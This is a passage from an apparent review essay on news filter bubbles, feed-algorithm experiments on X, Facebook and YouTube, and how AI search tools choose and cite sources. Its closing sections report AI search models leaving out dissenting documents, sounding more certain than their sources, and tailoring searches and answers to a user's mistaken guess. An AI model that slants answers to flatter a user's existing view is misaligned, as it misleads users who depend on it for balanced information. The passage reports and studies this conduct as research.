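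Sceptics of this reassuring picture reply that averages hide small groups. Suppose that 95 per cent of a city reads both outlets equally, while the other 5 per cent gets 95 per cent of its news from the Courier. The Courier's average share is then about 52 per cent, which looks harmless. But if members of the small group talk mainly to each other, the Courier's influence there is close to 0.95. The share of people who get news only from social media and video networks has also doubled since 2020, to 12 per cent. A survey of which channels people use cannot show whether this group is in a bubble, because a single platform carries many outlets.

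The Facebook data are the best evidence that some sources reach only one group, because González-Bailón and colleagues found that a substantial part of the news on the platform was consumed only by conservatives. But this finding describes who reads each outlet, not the mix of outlets each person reads. If conservatives spend a tenth of their time on an outlet that no liberal reads and the rest on outlets that everyone reads, the first outlet's audience is completely one-sided even though its readers spend most of their time on shared outlets.

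Both sides of the dispute also have to account for the news people get outside the platform studied. Suppose the Courier supplies 90 per cent of the news a resident sees on one app, but the app provides only a fifth of her news, and half of the rest also comes from the Courier. The Courier's share of all her news is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, so an audit of the app alone would exaggerate the imbalance. If the app were balanced but her other news favoured the Courier, a study of the app would understate the imbalance.

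Asking people about all their sources avoids this problem but relies on their own estimates. *Data-Driven Modeling of U.S. Ideological Dynamics* (2025) reports that Americans' accounts of what they see broadly match their own ideology, but cautions that it is hard for anyone to estimate all the political influences on them.

The evidence suggests that most people get information from a mix of sources, at least in the countries and on the platforms researchers have studied. It does not establish how many small groups lack that mix.

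### Observed shares and the models' thresholds

In Matta and colleagues' model, the thresholds for equally informative sources were 0.5 of the influence in a two-sided dispute and 0.75 when there was also a compromise halfway between the two sides. TikTok's overall lead of 20 points for Republican content would mean a 60 to 40 split if every political video took a side, which would pass the lower threshold but not the higher one. The split among partisan videos would reach the higher threshold, three to one, only if 60 per cent of the political videos were neutral.

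A group that supplies two thirds of a Twitter user's political posts would also fall between the two thresholds. The split is far more lopsided for the Turkish minorities, whose share was 2 per cent, but the other 98 per cent came from several competing groups, so that figure does not represent the influence of one dominant source.

Imbalances large enough to decide a yes-or-no question are therefore probably common, while those above three to one seem limited to particular groups, platforms or minority sources. Most of the measurements show people favoring their own side. A community becomes blind to a minority source only if most of its members lean the same way, and none of these researchers measured the complete news diets of a single community whose members talk to each other.

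Such data would be very useful, because conversation cannot raise a source's influence above the largest share that any member takes directly from it. A source's aggregate influence on each member is a weighted average of these direct shares across the group. If nobody in the town takes more than 70 per cent of her news directly from the Courier, its influence on every resident is at most 0.7, however much they talk.

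But this limit applies to attention, and nearly all the studies measure exposure. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) separates the two in an audit of a mobile news app by linking users' stated preferences to the stories the app displayed and the stories they opened. The difference between exposure and attention can reverse an imbalance, as it did for the resident who skipped half of the Courier's items, or make it worse. Bozdag and colleagues found that the posts people retweeted were much less diverse than those they received, with average scores of 0.43 for the Dutch users and 0.40 for the Turkish ones.

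People also trust some of what they read more than the rest. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 37 per cent say they trust most news most of the time, but only 22 per cent trust the news they find on social media. An outlet that accounts for a tenth of someone's exposure could have more than a tenth of the influence on them if it is the only one they trust.

Much of the opposing content that TikTok showed to Democratic accounts attacked Democrats. An auditor would count each of these videos as "cross-partisan" contact, although a viewer could watch hundreds of them without hearing what Republicans propose.

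## Field experiments that change what a feed shows

Several teams have randomly assigned real users to different feeds and compared their opinions afterwards. Most found little or no effect. The main exception is an experiment on X, which also provides the most direct evidence that a feed can change people's connections and that the change can outlast the feed.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

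In 2023, users of X could choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off. The polling company YouGov recruited active American users, of whom 4,965 completed surveys before and after the experiment, which lasted seven weeks on average. At the start, 76 per cent used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it, so some people switched and the rest kept the feed they had. About 85 per cent said they had mostly or always complied.

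The table shows the results at the end, in per cent.

| | Kept chronological feed | Turned algorithm on | Kept algorithmic feed | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lacks a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

Turning the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Users who did so were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. These estimates are imprecise, since only 580 people turned the algorithm on and 626 kept the chronological feed.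 The true effect on views of Zelensky could plausibly be from 2 to 13 points. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone at the median past about 5 per cent of the others.

Turning the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The same index changed by 0.017 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so the data rule out a reversal of 0.12. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their *affective polarisation*, the gap between how they feel about their own party and the other one.

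After seven weeks, people who had turned the algorithm on gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm shifts opinions and the shift persists. But the people who had originally chosen the chronological feed were older on average than the others, and more of them were white and had been to college. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, a person who likes to be in control might both avoid the algorithm and react more strongly to it.

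### The accounts that stayed

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's two feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one. The share from news organisations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one in the algorithmic feed, so a feed can apparently move opinions towards a side even when that side's posts are in the minority.

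This average combines parties that differed greatly. Among Republicans and independents, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. Among Democrats, the increase was larger, from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent, but their views hardly changed. The log-linear model with two options would predict something similar, because a small change in influence matters most to people near the threshold of one half. Gauthier and colleagues' simpler explanation is that Republicans and independents were more receptive to conservative messages. Their sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

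The algorithm also affected whom people followed. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, the reported figure for following conservative accounts was 11.7 per cent for those who turned the algorithm on and 8.0 per cent for those who did not. These figures are probably the average share of conservative accounts among those a person followed, although Gauthier and colleagues describe them as the likelihood of following any conservative account. The reported margin of error is about 3 points, whereas a yes-or-no measure in a sample this size would have a margin of about 5, and another chart in the paper labels the outcome as a share. If so, someone who followed 200 accounts would follow about 23 conservative ones after turning the algorithm on, compared with 16 otherwise.

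This comparison includes only 556 people, and the true difference could be anywhere from half a point to 7 points. The researchers collected the lists of followed accounts only at the end, so they assume that random assignment made the two groups alike at the start.

Following a new account still affects what people see after the algorithm is off, because the chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts. The researchers recorded what this feed would show people at the end of the experiment. Among those who had turned the algorithm on, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60 per cent. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way beforehand, so the difference must come from the accounts people followed during the experiment. In the network model's terms, the algorithm had changed their connection weights,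 and the new weights no longer depended on it. This evidence comes from even fewer people. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and if a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the whole sample, the comparison includes about 150 people.

The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) says that turning the algorithm on and off had different effects because users kept following conservative accounts. The paper itself claims only that this helps explain the difference. The more cautious claim is better, because no participant turned the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence that users kept following these accounts combines results from two different groups. Users newly exposed to the algorithm followed more conservative accounts, and long-standing users did not drop such accounts when they turned it off.

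### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Earlier experiments had mostly tested the effects of turning off or weakening a feed's algorithm. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not measurably change over three months.

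During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm to show people less news from untrustworthy sources immediately after the election. The experiment may therefore have compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less of this news than usual.

In another part of the same project, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023) kept the algorithm and changed the mix of sources. For three months, about half of the 23,377 American users in their sample received a feed that ranked posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower. The share of content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. The share from sources on the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, because much of the replacement content came from sources without a clear leaning.

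Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. Participants interacted less with like-minded content overall, but they partly made up for the change to their feeds by being more likely to interact with each like-minded post they saw.

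This is strong evidence that a moderate change to one platform's feed has little effect on an individual during an election, but weaker evidence against blindness to a source. Leaving out neutral sources, the like-minded share fell from 72 to 56 per cent, so people still saw more from the side they already agreed with. Under the log-linear rule with two equally informative sides, someone with this mix would not change her view. The effect would also be tiny under a proportional rule. If Facebook supplied a tenth of someone's political information, the like-minded share of the total would fall by less than 2 percentage points.

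The amount of political content was small too. The average participant saw 143 like-minded posts a day in the comparison group and 92 with the altered feed. For the typical American user, about 7 per cent of Facebook content was political. At that rate, the experiment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day from the average participant's feed.

### Adding outlets from the other side

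In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) changed connections directly by inviting Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets with a particular leaning. Random variation in what people saw on Facebook substantially changed the slant of the news sites they visited. Exposure to outlets from the other side also made people less negative about the opposing party, but Levy found no evidence that an outlet's leaning affected political opinions.

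Even after people subscribed to an opposing outlet, Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show them posts from that outlet than from a like-minded one. A resident of the town could therefore subscribe to both the Courier and the Gazette and still see mostly Courier stories. A minority source needs more than subscribers, because the algorithm may keep the connection weight low.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

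Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, made recommendations more one-sided. They built a site that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more. After each video, a slanted system offered three videos from the same side and one from the other, while a balanced system offered two from each.

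The slant affected what people watched. The share of liberal videos that liberals chose was 6 percentage points higher with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones, and the share of conservative videos that conservatives chose was 12 points higher. But opinions hardly changed, except in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05. In the fourth experiment, a sequence of increasingly extreme videos had no more effect than one that stayed equally extreme throughout.

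People watched for an average of 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of using YouTube. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group. Their participants also could not build up a list of subscriptions that would shape later sessions, and such a list seems to be how the algorithm on X had its lasting effect.

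### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to change where hostile partisan posts appeared in people's X feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts for ten days reduced affective polarisation by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new ranking systems on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to one of the systems or to the platforms' own ranking. On average, the new systems narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so the effect would reverse about two and a half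 years of that growth.

One of their systems, which comes close to giving minority sources a better connection, added posts from 95 credible news outlets with a range of political leanings, until news made up as much as 15 per cent of a person's feed. This reduced the index of affective polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. As in Levy's experiment, the added outlets changed how people felt about their political opponents but had no detectable effect on their knowledge of the news or their views on the issues.

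*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky that looked at what people think others believe. This matters for group blindness because a resident who overestimates support for the Courier's view may keep her doubts to herself. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), feeds that rank posts by expected engagement amplified toxic and emotionally charged political content, while a more varied feed amplified it less without making the platform less enjoyable.

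### Does persistence reconcile the results?

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have found no political effects when they switched an algorithm off because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. People on Facebook had already chosen their friends and pages with the algorithm's help, and posts from those friends and pages continued to fill the chronological feed. This explanation is plausible for the chronological-feed experiment but harder to apply to the other experiments.

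| Experiment | Change to the feed | Opinions on issues | Feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | Moved right | No change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | No change | No change |
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | No change | No change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded sources | No change | No change |
| Levy | New subscriptions | No change | Less negative |
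| Liu and colleagues | Slanted recommendations | Little change | No consistent change |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Not a main outcome | Slightly less polarised |

Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much people saw from like-minded accounts they already followed. If those accounts had been keeping people's opinions in place, showing fewer of their posts should have weakened the effect, but opinions did not change. Persistent follows therefore cannot explain this result, but persistent opinions might, since someone who has already decided that an investigation is unfair may not reconsider when she reads less about it.

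Levy's result also doesn't fit the explanation well. Levy gave people new subscriptions, much as X's algorithm led people to new follows, but found the opposite pattern, in which feelings changed but opinions didn't. The difference may be due to content, since Levy's participants received posts from news outlets, while X promoted activists and showed fewer posts from news outlets. Participants on X also chose the new accounts themselves, so they probably picked ones they already found persuasive.

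In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, reranking slightly affected the feelings of people who had already been using the platforms' algorithms for some time. So although the X experiment gives a good reason not to treat the 2020 null results as proof that algorithms are harmless, it does not reconcile all the experiments. Differences in platform, duration, content and survey questions probably matter too. A direct test would give half of a group of new users an algorithmic feed for several months, then switch it off for some of them and, for others, delete the follows they had gained from it.

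### Posts that people argue with

A more recent study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that X's algorithm promotes content that conflicts with users' values, which complicates the idea that an algorithm mainly shows people what they agree with. The researchers suggest this may happen because users reply to argue with posts they dislike, according to Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*. The effect was stronger for Democrats, according to the headline of Gault (2026), *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

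That explanation fits X's scoring formula, which favors posts likely to get replies. It also fits the X experiment, where posts averaged 722 comments in the algorithmic feed and 145 in the chronological feed. A Gazette reader who keeps correcting Courier stories might therefore see more of them.

An audit would count these posts, like the videos attacking Democrats on TikTok, as contact with the other side, but they might do little to persuade her. This is consistent with the finding that conservative content in Democrats' feeds nearly doubled with hardly any effect on their opinions. A group can thus see a minority source regularly without considering it fairly, even when the algorithm does not hide it.

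### Changes in what people write

Ranking may also affect people who never see a ranked feed. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn what will spread, and that over time this changes the information available to everyone.

If the Gazette's editors notice that their careful reports on water samples reach 200 people while an angry column about the mayor reaches 5,000, they might assign fewer reporters to the samples. The evidence would then become scarcer for all the Gazette's readers, including those who use a chronological feed or buy the printed paper.

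An experiment on individual users cannot detect this, because the people with and without the algorithm choose from the same pool of posts. If ranking had made every post in the pool angrier, comparing the two groups would not reveal it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they too held the supply of videos largely fixed. Stray and colleagues expect creators to respond if platforms permanently reward constructive posts, which would make the benefits larger than in their experiment. Clementson's argument is a convincing reason to study supply, but these experiments do not measure the size of the effect.

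### What individual randomisation misses

All of these experiments assigned feeds to individuals whose friends and neighbours mostly kept their usual ones. They therefore estimate

outcome with the new feed, others unchanged − outcome with the old feed, others unchanged

A platform or government that wants to change everyone's feed needs to know something else:

outcome when everyone has the new feed − outcome when everyone has the old feed

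The town shows how different the answers can be. Suppose each resident gives half of her attention to her feed and half to her neighbours, and every feed gives the Courier a 0.9 share. Researchers then give one resident a feed in which the Courier's share is 0.4. Her neighbours still pass on the old mix, so the Courier's influence on her is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

Under the log-linear rule with two equally informative outlets, she still settles on the Courier's view. The researchers could repeat this with hundreds of residents scattered across many such towns and find no effect on anyone's final view. But if everyone in town gets the new feed, the Courier's influence falls to 0.4 and the whole town adopts the Gazette's view.

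If a share p of the town gets the new feed, the Courier's influence on those residents is 0.65 − 0.25p, and they change their minds only when p exceeds 0.6. An experiment that changed the feeds of half the town would therefore also find no effect, although half is close to that threshold.

Experiments on real platforms have changed a far smaller share of feeds. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, and Nyhan and colleagues altered the feeds of about one in 20,000 of them. If they had picked participants at random, about 1 per cent of people with 200 friends would have had a friend with an altered feed.

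Stray and colleagues say that their design cannot estimate the effect of a platform changing everyone's feed. They expect a larger reduction in polarisation, because less polarised people share less polarising content. That is reasonable for a change that pushes everyone in the same direction, but the effect of changing everyone's feed can also be smaller. If personalisation gives a Gazette supporter more Gazette stories and all her neighbours more Courier stories, what she hears from them offsets some of the change in her own feed.

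### Randomising whole communities

Researchers could capture these effects by assigning feeds to communities. For a question like the town's, the experiment might run as follows:

1. Recruit many separate communities whose members mostly talk to each other, such as small towns or university campuses. Record all their news sources, whom they follow and how likely they think each rival claim is.
2. Randomly choose what share of each community will get a feed with more of the minority source: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or everyone. Then choose the individuals at random.
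3. Keep the feeds in place for several months, until opinions stop moving.
4. In a random half of the communities, have the minority source publish strong and accurate new evidence, and check whether opinions respond.
5. Restore the ordinary feeds and see which opinions and follows remain.

Comparing people with the new feed to their neighbours without it would measure the feed's effect on individuals. Comparing people who kept the old feed in different communities would show how much of the effect passes between members. None of the existing experiments included the lock-in test in step 4.

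Such an experiment would have to be large. People in the same community tend to resemble each other, so each additional member provides less new information. With m people per community and a correlation of ρ between members' answers, the effective sample is the number of people divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 communities of 100 people and a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same community, 5,000 participants provide about as much information as 840 independent ones. If each community has locked in on one view, the correlation is close to 1 and the 5,000 participants provide little more information than 50 independent ones would. The sample would therefore be least informative when lock-in, the effect researchers most want to find, is present, and they would need more communities rather than more people in each.

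They would also need a platform's cooperation, since a browser extension reaches only volunteers on desktop computers. Consent is a harder problem when an experiment affects people through their neighbours. A few hundred communities would be too small an audience to change what national outlets or celebrities publish, so even this design would mostly miss the changes in supply that concern Clementson.

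### The option of a feed without profiling

The European Union already gives users some choice of feed. Article 38 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that works without profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their interests. A chronological feed of followed accounts is the familiar example, but a list of the most popular posts could also comply.

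The X experiment suggests that this option is more useful before an algorithm has shaped a person's follows than afterwards. People who kept the chronological feed avoided the shift in opinion, while people who left the algorithmic feed still held much the same opinions seven weeks later. A regulator who accepts this result would want platforms to offer the choice when someone opens an account. Letting users see which accounts they followed because of a recommendation, and unfollow them all at once, would also help. Article 38 does not require that, and it does not require the feed without profiling to be the default. On X, about three quarters of the American participants were using the default when the experiment began.

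If few people take up the option, the community may not change at all. Suppose a fifth of the town switches to a feed that gives the two outlets equal shares, while everyone else's feed stays at nine to one. If everyone still gives half their attention to their neighbours, the Courier's influence is 0.66 on those who switched and 0.86 on the rest, and everybody still adopts the Courier's view. The rule would have given the switchers a real choice over their feeds, but the result would look like another null effect.

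A feed without profiling can be just as lopsided as a personalised one. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often among the accounts a person follows, and a popularity list could show the whole town the same Courier stories. The chronological feed increased the amount of news on X but also the amount of untrustworthy content on Facebook and Instagram, so its effect on quality depends on the platform. Article 38 covers the use of personal data to select content but does not require variety.

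## Experiments on AI answers as a route to sources

A feed shows a resident separate items and the outlet each one comes from. An AI search tool gives her a single answer drawn from multiple documents, so the tool largely determines how much of each outlet's content reaches her. Researchers have tested how these answers change what people read and search for, and have counted which outlets the tools cite.

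### How an answer can lose a source

Most of these tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*. The system searches a collection for documents related to the question, selects a few, and passes them to a language model, which merges them into one answer and cites some of them.

Suppose a resident asks an AI system whether the town's water is safe. The system retrieves ten articles, of which eight say the water is safe and two report contamination. If it picks five at random, it omits both contamination reports 22 per cent of the time, and if it picks three, it omits both 47 per cent of the time. The number of sources cited varies widely between tools. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search queries to five systems. A GPT model with web search cited a median of three sources, while Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited seven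 on average.

The dissenting articles might also not be among the ten. In an example from *Re:CAP* (2026), an answer about a central bank's decision can match the policy statement and the main news story but leave out the recorded dissents, even though the same archive contains them. Common quality checks compare an answer with the documents the system retrieved, so they cannot detect this omission. One remedy is to search several times, as the system in *WARP* (2026) does. It adds separate queries for good experiences, complaints and neutral facts, which recover opinions that an ordinary search ranks too low.

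Even if the system selects both dissenting articles, the answer might read only "tests show the water is safe, although some reports differ". Huang and colleagues looked for this kind of loss by splitting answers into single facts and estimating how well each cited source supported them. In Google's AI Overviews, support from forums and social media was 22 percentage points below the average for all cited sources, and support from sources with a negative tone, as a report of contaminated water is likely to have, was 14 points below it. These gaps do not show that the answers omitted anything important, since a source may be irrelevant or repeat the others. But readers are unlikely to find out whether anything important was left out, because people click only about one in twenty AI citation links, according to an estimate cited in Carragher's *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026).

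An AI answer can also sound more certain than its sources. Huang and colleagues found that the GPT model used tentative words such as "maybe" 40 per cent less often when it searched the web than when it answered from memory. They conclude that search removes hedging and preserves confident language, but the model also used words of certainty 30 per cent less often. They did not check whether the answers hedged less than their sources, so the model may have had less to be unsure about after searching.

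A researcher can separate these losses by holding the search results constant. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of AI agents, uses ten fixed search results for each question about the 2026 US midterm elections. If one of these results is a dissenting article and an agent's answer leaves it out, the search engine did not cause the omission.

### The Washington Post experiment

The largest experiment on AI answers and news reading ran on The Washington Post's website from 1 October to 7 November 2024, before the newspaper publicly launched its AI search. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 37,561 readers. When a reader first searched the site, the newspaper randomly assigned their browser to one of two groups, both of which searched the same archive. The 26,639 readers in the control group saw an ordinary list of results.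 The other 10,922 saw an AI answer, citing up to five articles, above the same kind of list.

The newspaper did not disclose exactly how it assigned readers, and the proportion who got AI answers varied from day to day. Lee and colleagues therefore tested their results by comparing readers who first searched on the same day. Adjusting for readers' earlier behaviour made little difference.

The researchers used a statistical model to divide each article among 58 topics. Each article a reader opened counted as one unit of consumption, split among its topics. Each AI answer shown on screen also counted as one unit, split according to the average topic mix of the articles it cited. The "shared" topics were the 14 that reached the most readers in the control group.

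| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Units per reader on the 14 shared topics | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Units per reader on the other 44 topics | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Readers who got at least one item mainly on a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Ten most popular topics' share of a reader's consumption | 40.7% | 36.7% |

The effective number of topics is four for someone who divides her reading equally among four topics, and lower if she favours one of them. This number also rose for the whole audience, from 44.4 to 46.4.

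Readers therefore had more in common, even though a larger share of their consumption went to less popular topics. This was possible because total consumption grew. Consumption of the shared topics rose by 69 per cent and consumption of the others by 95 per cent, so the shared topics fell from about 50 to 46 per cent of the total. For example, two readers might each start with one item about the election and one about a hobby the other doesn't share. If each then reads two items about the election and three about her hobby, they have twice as much in common, but the election's share of their reading falls from a half to two fifths.

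The shift towards less popular topics is better supported than the increase in shared consumption. That increase comes almost entirely from the answers and depends on counting each answer as a whole article, although answers added only 126 words per reader to about 1,800 words of opened articles. If an answer counts as half an article, the increase falls from 69 to 35 per cent. When Lee and colleagues counted only opened articles, the proportion of readers reached by a shared topic fell slightly, to 35.1 per cent. The shift towards less popular topics remained, but individual readers no longer covered a detectably wider range.

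Lee and colleagues also compared every pair of readers within each group. The average amount that two readers had in common more than tripled, from 0.05 to 0.15 units. However, a pair counts as zero if either reader had no measured consumption. The proportion of readers with measured consumption rose from 60 to 89 per cent, which alone would more than double the average. Among these readers, whether AI answers made their mix of topics more alike depended on how the researchers assigned topics to articles.

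It is unclear why reading shifted towards less popular topics. Readers with AI answers searched 29 per cent more often, but the researchers found no evidence that these readers asked about less popular topics, or that the AI answers cited articles on less popular topics than the ordinary results did.

The experiment has two limits that are important for group blindness. It covers a single publisher's archive, so it cannot show what happens when a tool chooses between publishers. If the Courier added AI answers to its own website, residents might read about more topics there without seeing a Gazette story. The researchers also measured topics rather than opposing viewpoints. An article that calls the water safe and one that calls it contaminated are about the same topic, so an answer based only on the first would score the same as one based on both.

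The results are good evidence against the idea that AI answers leave readers with nothing in common, but they provide no evidence against lock-in, which becomes more likely when everyone gets the same information.

### Whether people ask for confirmation

The question also affects what a tool retrieves. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a controversial subject, such as universal health care, and write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4. Both tools searched the same 47 documents, of which 18 were in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

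For each person, the researchers subtracted the share of queries that opposed their existing view from the share that supported it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with ordinary search, 15 with the chatbot, and 16 with a chatbot that cited its sources. People made about three and a half queries each with the chatbots, so the chatbot differences amount to roughly one more supporting query than opposing query for every two people.

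Participants' stated attitudes and the balance of their essays did not differ significantly between the systems. But when they then read two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users showed a stronger preference than the others for the article that matched their existing views. Sharma and colleagues call this polarisation, a strong term given that participants' attitudes had not measurably changed.

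A second experiment, with 223 people, included some biased chatbots. The difference was 43 points when the chatbot favoured the user's own view and 16 when it was neutral. Users whose chatbot favoured their view did not rate it as significantly more biased towards them than users of the neutral chatbot did. A chatbot that argued against users' views led them to write somewhat more balanced essays, but they still asked for about as much confirmation.

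These are early results from short sessions with a 2023 model. Two newer studies also suggest that chat narrows what people look for. In the diary study *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people using ChatGPT to learn about nutrition began with narrower and more personal questions than people using Google. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looking for live events did worse with chat alone than with ordinary filters, because they had to guess what was available and the chatbot's answers reflected those guesses. Chat combined with filters worked about as well as filters alone. The Washington Post also kept its ordinary results below the AI answer, so its findings may not apply well to chat-only tools.

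### Which outlets the tools cite

Audits across publishers show that citations are strongly concentrated. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed 366,087 citations in answers that 12 models gave to real users between March and May 2025. About 9 per cent were to news outlets.

| Company | Top 20 outlets' share of news citations | News outlets cited | Gini coefficient |
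|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 707 | 0.83 |
| Google | 31.9% | 881 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 1,430 | 0.77 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every cited outlet gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single outlet gets nearly all of them. Perplexity has a higher coefficient than Google partly because it cited many outlets only once or twice. The top 20 outlets' share of citations is a better measure of dependence on a few sources. Reuters alone received 22.8 per cent of the OpenAI models' news citations.

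In Britain, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, tested ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, reports that on average 34 per cent of each tool's citations of journalism went to a single news brand, which varied between tools. According to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, the BBC appeared in 52.5 per cent of AI Overviews and 36 per cent of Perplexity's answers, but in none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58 per cent of its answers. IPPR's *Revealed* attributes the BBC's absence partly to unclear rules between AI companies and publishers. A tool can therefore lose a source for legal or commercial reasons before it retrieves anything.

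Popular outlets would dominate citations even if AI tools only followed readers' habits. To account for this, in October 2026 Carragher compared the concentration of citations with that of web traffic in up to 77 countries, measuring concentration as the sum of all outlets' squared shares. On this index, a 90–10 split between two outlets scores 1.64 times as high as an even split. In the main dataset, citations were more concentrated than traffic for all five systems, with median ratios from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini. Some of this extra concentration may be unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few sources.

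Carragher also found that the systems' rankings of outlets are more alike than web traffic can explain. The typical correlation between two systems' rankings was 0.65, compared with the 0.26 expected from each system's correlation with traffic. This suggests that the systems favor some of the same outlets for reasons other than traffic, although errors in the traffic estimates would also make the expected figure too low.

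Yang, by contrast, found that different companies' models cited quite different news outlets. The two results are compatible, because two tools can rank outlets in a similar order even if the top outlet gets a fifth of one tool's citations and a fiftieth of the other's. Citation counts are also imperfect. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that the tools invented links and cited republished copies of articles, so the linked outlet may not have done the reporting.

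### Tailored answers and uniform ones

AI answers could fragment a population if a tool tailors them to each user, or make the whole population depend on the same few sources if it gives everyone much the same answer.

An AI tool can tailor its answer to a user's opinion without a profile of her, because her question may contain that opinion. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave AI models questions about fictional people and events, sometimes adding a wrong guess and asking the model to check it. When the question included the guess, GPT-5.6 Luna's searches were 55.5 percentage points less likely to turn up any evidence against it, and the model's accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 found and opened the contrary evidence as often with the guess as without it, but its accuracy still fell by 15 points. Claude Opus 5 and two other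 Claude models showed no detectable effect. This kind of tailoring is therefore avoidable, though the test used a simple search engine and documents of fewer than twenty words.

AI answers can also direct users to different sources depending on the language they use. Carragher found that when people asked about a country in its own language, 16.7 per cent of citations to that country's outlets were to state-controlled media, compared with 6 per cent when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference.

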